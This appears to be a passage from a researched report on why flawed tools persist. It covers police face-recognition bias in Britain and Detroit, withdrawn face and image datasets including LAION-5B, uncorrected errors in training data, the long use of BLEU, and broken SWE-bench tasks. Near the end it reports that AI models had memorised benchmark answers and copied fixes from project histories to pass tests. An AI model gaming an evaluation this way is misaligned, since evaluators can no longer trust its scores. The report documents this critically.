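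That figure gives little information about false matches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reached 99%. At 0.8, when no true match existed, nearly one in ten searches for Black women returned a stranger. The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to say which threshold they use.

The laboratory did supply an argument that helps the police, which is that whom officers search for can affect the candidate lists more than the software's bias does. It recalculated the results as if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, so that about 10% of the people searched for were Black. At a threshold of 0.7, Black people then made up 25% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, compared with 49% if officers searched equally for every group. That 25% is still well above their share of the searches.

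Pete Fussey, who had independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He also argued that false matches waste police time. In asking this question, he assumes that many of the lost leads were true. If most were false, the police would have lost little under the stricter setting, and the forces' complaint would mainly reflect a preference for having some name to pursue.

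The central question in the dispute is how well the human checks work. The software selects strangers because they resemble the suspect, so officers find it harder to tell the two faces apart than they would with a random photograph. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the national police inspectorate, HMICFRS, judged the searches a valuable tool when officers use them properly, but found that some less experienced investigators did not know they had to corroborate a match. A match does not count as evidence of identification, but Biometric Update reported that about a third of officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on the subject in the past year.

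Supervision was also weak. Each police force is supposed to audit 1% of its search records. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, only two forces had audited the correct number, seven had appointed no auditor, and 22 had sent in incomplete returns or none.

By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches to the police chiefs. The New Statesman later described the arrest of Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary about 100 miles away. He said he had never been to the city where the burglary took place. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, which is weak reassurance given the state of the records.

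Police do not always choose the riskier option. Essex Police stopped using live face recognition, which scans passers-by against a watchlist, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* dates the last deployment to August 2025. It is unclear why the force stopped then, but campaigners had already obtained and published its inadequate assessment of how the system affected different groups. The national database's bias was still confidential, and outsiders could not press police chiefs about a threshold change they did not know about.

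### Disclosure and the delayed replacement

The Home Office published the laboratory's results on 4 December 2025, the day it opened a consultation on laws for wider police use of the technology. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, although police chiefs had known for more than a year. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

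Part of the problem was that the software was old. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, released in 2020, although the company had reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The national police system had used the same version for about four years. Buolamwini had also criticized Amazon's customers for running outdated versions.

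The Home Office chose to buy different software from the French company Idemia. In the laboratory's test, it found every person who was in the collection and returned no strangers for any group, over a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. If it performed as well in use, police would not have to choose between leads and fairness. But the test photographs were easy, because the old software, with no threshold, had already ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The new software is better at rejecting strangers, and poor camera footage will be a harder test of that.

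In December 2025 the Home Office planned operational tests of the new software for early 2026 and expected it to enter service that year. In November 2026 it was promising to make the software available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Meanwhile the Home Office and police chiefs relied on retraining, reissued guidance and new equality assessments. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in November 2026 that forces were still using the old software at biased settings. Forces were also making more search requests, over 300,000 a year compared with about 250,000 in 2024.

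### The American pauses and the Detroit settlement

In the United States, the companies selling face recognition acted before the police did. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racist policing spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Two days later Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year, and the day after that Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it. *Gender Shades* and its follow-up had already given critics figures to cite, but the protests determined when the companies acted.

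The pauses lasted longer than many of this kind. Congress did not pass the law that Amazon and Microsoft wanted, and in 2021 Amazon extended its ban until further notice. Microsoft also kept its ban, and in 2024 it added a similar restriction for American police on its service for OpenAI's models. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it first appeared. In 2023 the company won a contract to build a biometric matching platform, including face matching, for the British Home Office, and said the work was not general-purpose face recognition.

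The companies' announcements had little effect on policing, because American forces mostly bought from specialist suppliers that made no such promise. Detroit used software from DataWorks Plus. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours over watches stolen from a shop. A face search had returned his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match for a blurry security image, and a shop security contractor who had only watched the footage then picked him out of a set of photographs. His case became public two weeks after the announcements, and that month James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed,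 again after a face search and a photo line-up.

The line-up is a weak check on the software's match, even though it looks independent. The software has searched a huge collection for someone who resembles the suspect, and the police then place that person beside others chosen with less care. A witness is likely to pick the closest resemblance, regardless of who committed the crime. An operator comparing faces on a British candidate list has a similar problem.

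Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face search, or put a person in a photo line-up based on a search without other evidence linking them to the crime. They must train officers in the technology's limits and review every case since 2017 in which they used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The rules do not change the software or its threshold. British guidance also forbids officers to treat a match as proof, but a federal court can enforce Detroit's rules for four years. The settlement does not bind other American police departments.

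## Does withdrawing a dataset end its use?

Withdrawing a public dataset rarely ends its use, because the maintainer cannot recall the copies and derivatives that other people already hold. Britain's police chiefs, by contrast, could change the search setting for every force at once, and change it back.

### Two withdrawals in 2019

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, for training face-recognition software. The people were supposed to be celebrities, but MegaPixels, an investigation of face datasets by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, showed that some were private individuals and that Microsoft had collected the pictures from the internet without consent. DukeMTMC held video of people walking around Duke University's campus. After the same investigation, Duke found that its researchers had broken the terms of their ethics approval by filming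 outdoors and releasing the footage without protections. Both datasets went offline in April 2019.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, looked at what researchers did next. They listed the known derivatives of each dataset and gathered papers citing the dataset or a derivative. One of them read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which data each had used. For comparison, they included Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection of face photographs that stayed online.

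| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing it or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used it or a derivative | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derivative datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |

Peng and colleagues sampled about 20% of the papers citing the two withdrawn datasets. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample was typical, all the citing papers from that year used them roughly 270 and 365 times, respectively. The researchers regard their counts as minimums because they kept finding derivatives that were not on their list, and they did not try to measure use by companies.

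Publication delays may account for some of the 2020 papers, but not for the later evidence. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) compares methods on DukeMTMC and one other dataset, chosen because they were the most widely used in the works it covers. The review notes that Duke has retracted the dataset and that some researchers still use it. Such counts cannot show how much more the dataset would have been used without the withdrawal.

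### Copies and derivatives

*A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that somebody uploaded the original MS-Celeb-1M files to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed them. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere. Duke's withdrawal worked in that narrow sense, but DukeMTMC had the higher count in 2020.

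Most researchers were using a derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID. The original was used to test tracking of people across several cameras. The derivative consists of small pictures of individuals cropped from that footage, and is used to test re-identification, which means recognising the same person in images from different cameras. Its makers needed no new filming or labelling, because the original already recorded where each person stood in each frame. As far as Peng and colleagues could determine, a program could create the derivative automatically. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal, at least 116 of which used a derivative.

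A derivative can also add a problem that the original didn't have. Re-identification can be used for surveillance, and the Duke researchers said they had never intended their data for recognising people. Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined across the three datasets, 21 enabled a new application, such as recognising faces behind masks. Seven added labels to the pictures, including race, gender and "attractiveness".

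Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 of them were still available after Microsoft withdrew the dataset. A developer can build face recognition from one of these models without ever opening the dataset, and may not know that it was withdrawn.

Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, searched again in December 2022 and found only four projects using MS-Celeb-1M. They compared this with the earlier 21 and concluded that use was declining. The comparison is weak because they searched by the dataset's name, whereas Peng and colleagues had looked for the kinds of model commonly trained on it. In a separate survey of popular image-software projects, Chen and colleagues found that six of the 116 that named their datasets still used a withdrawn one.

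### Licences and missing explanations

A licence could in principle bind people who already have a copy. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited anyone from passing on the dataset or its derivatives, but it disappeared along with the website that hosted both the licence and the data. Of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three repeated the non-commercial restriction, while 18 offered the models under licences that allow commercial use. Duke's looser licence let people adapt and share its data for non-commercial purposes, so creating DukeMTMC-ReID required no permission.

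It is unclear whether a dataset's licence covers a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues collected 14 online discussions of the question. Some participants said that most people ignored such licences and that it would be hard to prove what a company had trained its model on. Representatives of PyTorch and Keras, two of the most popular toolkits for building models, suggested that commercial use was generally acceptable but would not give an official answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the licences they found.

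Maintainers could at least have told people to stop using the data. By 2021, Microsoft's site for MS-Celeb-1M carried only filler text. When the Financial Times asked, the company said it had removed the data because "the research challenge is over". One of Duke's researchers apologised in the student newspaper and explained the breach of ethics rules, but the dataset's own page just stopped loading. Luccioni and colleagues compared six cases in which maintainers had removed all or part of a dataset. In three, the site gave no explanation, and only the maintainers of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies.

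Legal caution may explain some of this silence, since plaintiffs can quote a maintainer who admits to a privacy breach. In 2019 the New York Times suggested that MegaFace, another collection of faces, might violate an Illinois privacy law. The University of Washington team behind it then withdrew the data, saying that its goals had been met and that maintenance was a burden. But a notice that a competition has ended gives users no reason to delete their copies.

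### Tiny Images and ImageNet

The withdrawal of Tiny Images was the most explicit of the six. Its maintainers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had gathered 80 million pictures by searching the internet for words from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the labels included racist and misogynist slurs. The maintainers withdrew the dataset later that year, which Birhane (2021) counts in *Automating Ambiguity* as one result of the audit. They explained that the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for anyone to reliably find and remove the offensive ones.

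Two datasets drawn from Tiny Images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stayed online and remain standard tests for image software. Among the 116 projects in Chen and colleagues' survey, ten used CIFAR. CIFAR's makers chose their own categories, such as aeroplane, frog and truck, and had people check the pictures, so the slurs did not carry over. But CIFAR-100 does have categories for men, women and children, and nobody asked the people in those pictures for consent either. Keeping CIFAR was reasonable as far as the slurs were concerned, but the lack of consent called for a review. Luccioni and colleagues found no systematic practice of reviewing datasets related to a withdrawn one.

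CIFAR also has a technical fault. Up to 10% of its test pictures have near-copies in the training set, so a model can score points by memorising. In 2020, two researchers published a version with the duplicates replaced, but many others kept using the original.

ImageNet's maintainers removed part of their dataset and kept the rest. ImageNet, published in 2009, also takes its categories from WordNet, and 2,832 of them describe people. In 2019 Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, and the artist Trevor Paglen publicised the insulting ones. In their own review, the maintainers judged 1,593 of the categories potentially offensive and found that only 158 of the others described something visible in a picture. They removed more than 600,000 images, and in 2021 they blurred the faces of people who appear incidentally in other pictures.

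The labels would have offended people in 2009 as well, so Peng and colleagues asked why the criticism took ten years. They suggested that public concern had grown and that such criticism had become easier to publish, partly because a conference on fairness in computing had begun in 2018.

The removal changed little in practice, mainly because few people used the removed part. Most models described as trained on ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, only three of which are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). ImageNet was the most common dataset in Chen and colleagues' survey, with 35 projects. The removal did not change models already trained on the full collection, and uncorrected copies of the dataset still circulate.

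### LAION and the models already trained

The problem of existing models is clearest with LAION, a German non-profit whose datasets were used to train many of the first popular image generators. Its datasets are lists of web links to pictures, each with a caption. In August 2021 it released a list of 400 million links. Within two months, Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe published an audit reporting that the dataset contained pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs. LAION's next release, in March 2022, was more than ten times as large. LAION included automatic ratings of how likely each picture was to be unsafe, but left the filtering to users.

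In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the larger list, LAION-5B, included links to images of child sexual abuse. Because possessing such images is illegal, he compared digital fingerprints of the linked files with those of known abuse images instead of looking through the pictures, and sent likely matches to organisations that may lawfully check them. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008. LAION responded by taking both lists offline within days, whereas the criticism of 2021 had led to ratings but no withdrawal.

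LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. It still has about 5.5 billion entries. Anyone who holds an old copy or a derivative can compare it with the new list and delete any entries that the new list lacks. This is a better remedy than Microsoft or Duke offered, because owners can clean derivatives that LAION doesn't know about, though only if they make the effort.

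Withdrawing a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, had been trained on part of LAION-5B. Thiel recommended that distributors stop offering versions without added safeguards. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2024 without saying why, but other users re-uploaded copies. Even retraining on the cleaned list might have limited benefit. Thiel thought that a model could generate abuse images largely by combining what it had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children, although the illegal images probably had some influence too.

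Regulators have sometimes forced the deletion of a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Ever, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition software on its customers' pictures without properly telling them. Ever had to delete the pictures of customers who had deactivated their accounts and the models it had developed from users' pictures. That order applied to one company that held both the data and the models, whereas no single party holds all the copies of Stable Diffusion.

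### Corrections that do not reach training data

Published corrections, like withdrawals, can go unnoticed. A dataset of German bank customers, used since 1994 to test credit-scoring methods, had a faulty key to its codes, so a tenant appears as a homeowner. Ulrike Grömping, a statistician, traced the original papers and published a corrected version under a new name in 2019. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that researchers have still widely used the old version.

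Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for the same pattern in the text used to train language models. He checked whether mistakes that an authority had already corrected were still in the training data. In a collection of European Union laws, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) remained. One French text gives one year as the minimum time employers must keep certain records, instead of the corrected two. The high percentage is less surprising given that the collection holds laws as first published and Gracia found no correction notices in it, but it does show that whoever assembled the collection had not added them.

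Gracia also searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023 for training language models. He looked for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Journals retract papers for many reasons, including plagiarism, so some of these papers may contain correct results. About 27% of the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results, and 22% cited fake papers or manipulated review.

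The harm to models is harder to establish. Gracia asked five language models 59 questions whose answers a correction had changed. In 57% of the responses, the models gave neither the faulty nor the corrected answer. When they gave one of the two, it was the faulty one 45% of the time (uncertainty range 31% to 60%). He also compared a model trained on a large legal collection that includes these laws with the general model it came from. He expected the legal model to prefer the faulty passages more often, but it did not. He therefore does not claim that the models' mistakes come from the datasets he examined.

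Gracia reports that several of his checks failed. His first rule for finding uncorrected laws was right in only 24 of 30 test cases, so he changed it after seeing the results, and the 95.5% figure depends on the new rule. His rule for matching retracted papers also fell short at first, with 25 of 30 right, but he kept it and it was right in 145 of 150 more cases. He abandoned an attempt to estimate how often web pages repeat the errors in EU law after its check failed twice. A single AI model did the reading and classifying, and the only human reviewer was a law student who saw a few examples. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. The count of retracted papers seems reasonably secure after the second test, but a lawyer needs to review the figures that depend on judging how serious an error is.

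Gracia's most useful result is that labels helped models identify corrections. When the models saw the faulty and corrected passages side by side, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a note saying which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, and Gracia did not test labels in training data. But the result suggests that the missing information is often just a notice, which the EU, the publishers' registry Crossref and others already issue in machine-readable form.

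### Notices, identifiers and conference rules

Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard notice for withdrawn datasets. In it, the maintainer would give reasons, name the affected derivatives, set a timetable, explain how users can appeal and say who may still see the data. A permanent identifier, like those journals assign to articles, would lead to the notice after the data had gone, and a conference or professional body would keep a central register. A sealed copy for auditors would answer Crawford and Paglen's earlier objection that when datasets vanish, researchers cannot study what shaped the systems trained on them.

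None of the 38 datasets whose management Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier, and Luccioni and colleagues cite a finding that only about 3% of computer-vision datasets did. Hugging Face and the data-science site Kaggle now offer permanent identifiers. Papers with Code, a site that tracked datasets and results, placed a warning on its Tiny Images page telling visitors not to use the data. Such warnings last only as long as the host keeps the site running, and Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it in 2025. Longjohn and colleagues still found no standard procedure for withdrawing datasets in 2024, and *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposed one for benchmarks. It argues that benchmarks should be easier to retire than training data, because researchers can run a replacement on existing models without retraining them.

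Conferences have more power than maintainers to end a dataset's use, since researchers need them to publish. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, added advice on withdrawn datasets to its *Author Guidelines* (2022) in November 2021, two and a half years after the withdrawals. Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, names DukeMTMC-ReID and MS-Celeb-1M. It advises authors to generally avoid such datasets, but allows their use if a fair comparison is otherwise impossible and the author justifies this in detail. The more widely a withdrawn dataset has been used, the easier it is to claim this exception. Authors who work on re-identification, for example, can often do so because much of the earlier work reports its results on DukeMTMC.

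There is little evidence about how strictly reviewers apply the rule. The 2025 review of re-identification shows that DukeMTMC results were still circulating well after the rule was introduced, but its figures come from papers of various dates, so they do not show that reviewers accepted new DukeMTMC results. Rules that conferences can check at submission are easier to enforce. CVPR expects authors to cite the datasets they use and state the version, and the datasets track at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asked in 2025 for a machine-readable description with each new dataset. These descriptions will make future withdrawals easier to trace, but they do not affect the copies of DukeMTMC-ReID that researchers downloaded years ago.

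## Why do researchers keep using measures they know are flawed?

The need to compare results with earlier ones keeps flawed measures in use. For the same reason, CVPR lets authors use a withdrawn dataset if they could not otherwise make a fair comparison. A measure is harder to withdraw than a dataset because it is often only a formula. BLEU, the standard score for machine translation, is the longest-running case of a flawed measure staying in use. Researchers have published evidence against it since at least 2006, and translation papers still report it more often than any other score.

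### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced BLEU in *Bleu: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*, because human judges are slow and expensive. A program compares a system's output with one or more reference translations written by people. It counts how many single words of the output also appear in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Dividing each count by the number of such sequences in the output gives four precisions, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub>. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a reference, so a system gains nothing by writing "the" ten times. The score is

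BLEU = BP × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup>, where *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was most likely to get right. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100.

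Suppose the reference is "the doctor told him to stop smoking". One system writes "the physician advised him to quit smoking" and another writes "the doctor told him to start smoking".

| | "the physician advised him to quit smoking" | "the doctor told him to start smoking" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
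| Matching four-word sequences | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.64 |

The good translation scores zero, because a single precision of zero makes the whole product zero, while the translation with the opposite meaning scores 0.64. In practice the program adds up the matches over a whole test set, often about a thousand sentences, so one sentence rarely matters much. But every good translation in unexpected words still lowers the total. A second reference containing "physician" and "quit" would have helped here, and BLEU allows for several references. Older test sets typically provide only one, as Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*

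### Twenty years of criticism

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They took a machine translation of one news sentence and cut it between any two neighbouring words that did not appear together in a reference translation. Shuffling the pieces could produce at least 40,320 versions with a similar score, few of them readable.

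In a 2005 NIST evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation systems, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. Across seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each translation had kept. Without the entry the judges ranked first, it accounted for 87%. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. The other six came from fully automatic statistical systems of similar design, most of them tuned to BLEU.

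The same thing happened with a fully automatic system. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, which translated by rules, with a statistical system that they had trained on only 1/64 of the available data. The statistical system had a slightly higher BLEU score, but three judges who rated 300 sentences from each system found Systran far better than expected from its score. The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking small changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. They also suspected that the field had dropped some good ideas, such as using grammatical information, because those ideas had failed to raise BLEU scores.

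The criticism had little effect on what people published. In 2018 NAACL, one of the field's main conferences, gave Papineni and colleagues its Test-of-Time award for BLEU. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 translation papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020 and found that 98.8% used BLEU. In 74.3% of the papers, BLEU was the only evidence of quality, with no other metric and no human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020 that share was 82.1%. During the same decade researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that they said agreed better with human judges, but 89% of these were never used in a translation paper at these conferences, except in the papers that proposed them.

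Later surveys show some movement towards learned metrics, which are neural networks that compare meaning instead of matching words. The best known is COMET, a 2020 metric trained on human ratings of translations. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, counted the metrics used in papers from two leading conferences. Yang and colleagues used language models to extract the same kind of information from a much larger collection of papers.

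| Survey | Translation papers | Years | Report BLEU | Report COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie and colleagues | 769 | 2010–2020 | 98.8% | not counted separately |
| Cavalin and colleagues | 345 | 2020–2023 | 98.8% | 10.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | about 850 | 2020–2025 | 81.5% | at least 18% |

Some of BLEU's apparent fall probably comes from the method, because the language models sometimes put papers in the wrong category. Among papers that dealt only with translation, 87.4% reported BLEU. The ranking by year is firmer evidence. In 2025 BLEU was still the most common metric in translation papers, and COMET was second, as it had been since 2022.

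Competitions have moved further from the old metrics than most researchers have. Learned metrics now dominate the ranking of systems at WMT, the field's annual translation contest, according to *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025). The organisers of its 2022 metrics contest put "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their results paper. But most authors have added a learned metric and kept the old one. For example, the thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (January 2026) introduces BLEU first among its main metrics and the learned metric COMET after it.

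### Comparing with earlier papers

Marie and colleagues assumed that researchers ignored the new metrics because they wanted to compare their scores with earlier ones, or because they felt they knew what a difference of one BLEU point meant. This lock-in is weaker than a typist's to a keyboard layout, since a researcher can report a second score with a few minutes of extra computing. Leaving BLEU out is riskier. One reviewer for a 2017 conference was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave scores on METEOR, an older rival metric, but none on BLEU. This pressure explains why researchers kept reporting BLEU, but not why three quarters of the papers reported nothing else. They probably did so because few reviewers asked for more.

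The comparisons are also less reliable than they look. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of the papers copied scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the earlier systems. Such copying was rare before 2015. But BLEU depends on how a program splits text into words and treats capitals and punctuation. Marie and colleagues took the output of one Japanese-to-English system from the 2020 WMT contest and applied processing steps that researchers commonly use. Its score rose from 25.5 to 27.8, although the translation was the same. The system with the highest BLEU score in the contest had beaten it by only 1.1 points. Human judges had preferred the lower-scoring system, which also scored better on chrF, a metric that counts matching sequences of characters.

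Matt Post had described this problem in 2018 and released SacreBLEU, a program that calculates BLEU in a standard way and prints a signature of its settings. It spread faster than any replacement for BLEU. Cavalin and colleagues found that 183 of the 341 papers that reported BLEU referred to it. An author gives up almost nothing by adopting SacreBLEU, because the paper still has the score that reviewers expect. Researchers outside translation report how they calculated BLEU less often. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) surveyed papers on computer-written text of all kinds and found that 63.6% of those using BLEU gave no details of the calculation.

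### The case for keeping BLEU

BLEU takes little compute, and two people who use the same settings get the same score. Almost everyone reported it for two decades, so no newer metric has a comparable record of progress. Even Marie and colleagues consider it valid when people use it properly. Learned metrics also have problems, and some criticism of COMET resembles earlier criticism of BLEU.

Language coverage is a stronger reason to keep using flawed metrics. Learned metrics work for roughly the hundred languages with the most data, but almost 7,000 languages lack enough text even to train a translation system. In practice, researchers working on those languages must choose between a metric that matches words or characters and human judges, who may be hard to find.

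Cavalin and colleagues also argue that BLEU has a worse reputation than it deserves because of how the usual software calculates it by default. The software adds up the matches over the whole test set and divides once, so long sentences count for more than short ones. Researchers can instead score each sentence and average the results, but only one of the 345 papers did so. On translations from the 2023 WMT contest, the standard version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.43 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging by sentence raised this to 0.78, compared with 0.92 for COMET.

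That is a large gain from a change that needs no new metric. But it comes from a single contest, and the human scores covered only three language pairs. A second set of human scores, covering eight pairs, gave a similar result. COMET could score all of these languages, so the test does not show how well averaged BLEU would work for languages COMET cannot handle. Reporting BLEU still seems defensible, but not as the only metric for languages that a learned metric covers.

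Researchers sometimes change their measures quickly. Yang and colleagues found that the share of papers on computer-written text that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. In translation, where BLEU was entrenched, hardly any papers did so before 2025. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used such a judge compared its verdicts with human ones, the kind of check that critics of BLEU had asked for. In papers the team read by hand, the typical correlation between the model's ratings of fluency or coherence and people's ratings was about 0.4 or lower.

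### A benchmark with faulty tests

A leading AI company dropped a popular software engineering benchmark 18 months after releasing it. SWE-bench, published in 2023, measures how well AI models repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the repair, and has to fix it. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, and others check that nothing else has broken.

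Some tasks in SWE-bench were vague, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500, which it released with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). Scores on SWE-bench Verified became standard in announcements of new models.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demanded details of a particular solution. One test could pass only if the model had created a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features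 that the description had not asked for.

The auditors deliberately chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. They found about 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500, or 16%, and the share is higher if some of the unaudited tasks are faulty too. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

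OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A higher score could therefore mean that a model remembered more of the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

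### The replacement fails too

The data company Scale AI had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, with harder tasks that it expected models not to have seen. One day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to switch to it. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked whether the model had done what the task required. In one task, a correct solution would fail because the tests came from a version of the software that still contained a bug. A commenter later reported that an audit of the whole set had found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and said that the benchmark's maintainers had not replied.

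In July 2026 OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers saw only the flagged tasks, so their count leaves out any broken tasks among the other 445. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

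The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models could not have scored much above 70% if they had failed every broken task, so either some of those tasks were too easy, or models had guessed or remembered what the tests required. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

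The LessWrong author had been right about the main point five months earlier, with a smaller sample and far fewer resources. It is unclear whether the post influenced OpenAI, which did not mention it in its retraction.

### Why OpenAI moved faster than translation researchers

One reason is that scores on a flawed measure can still have room to rise. OpenAI abandoned both benchmarks after the best scores had reached about 80%, which left little room for a better model to stand out. BLEU doesn't saturate in this way. The best scores in the two 2020 WMT contests that Marie and colleagues examined were 26.6 and 36.9 out of 100, so later papers could still report improvements. Saturation may have mattered more than the warnings in OpenAI's decision, since other people had documented faults in SWE-bench Verified before February 2026.

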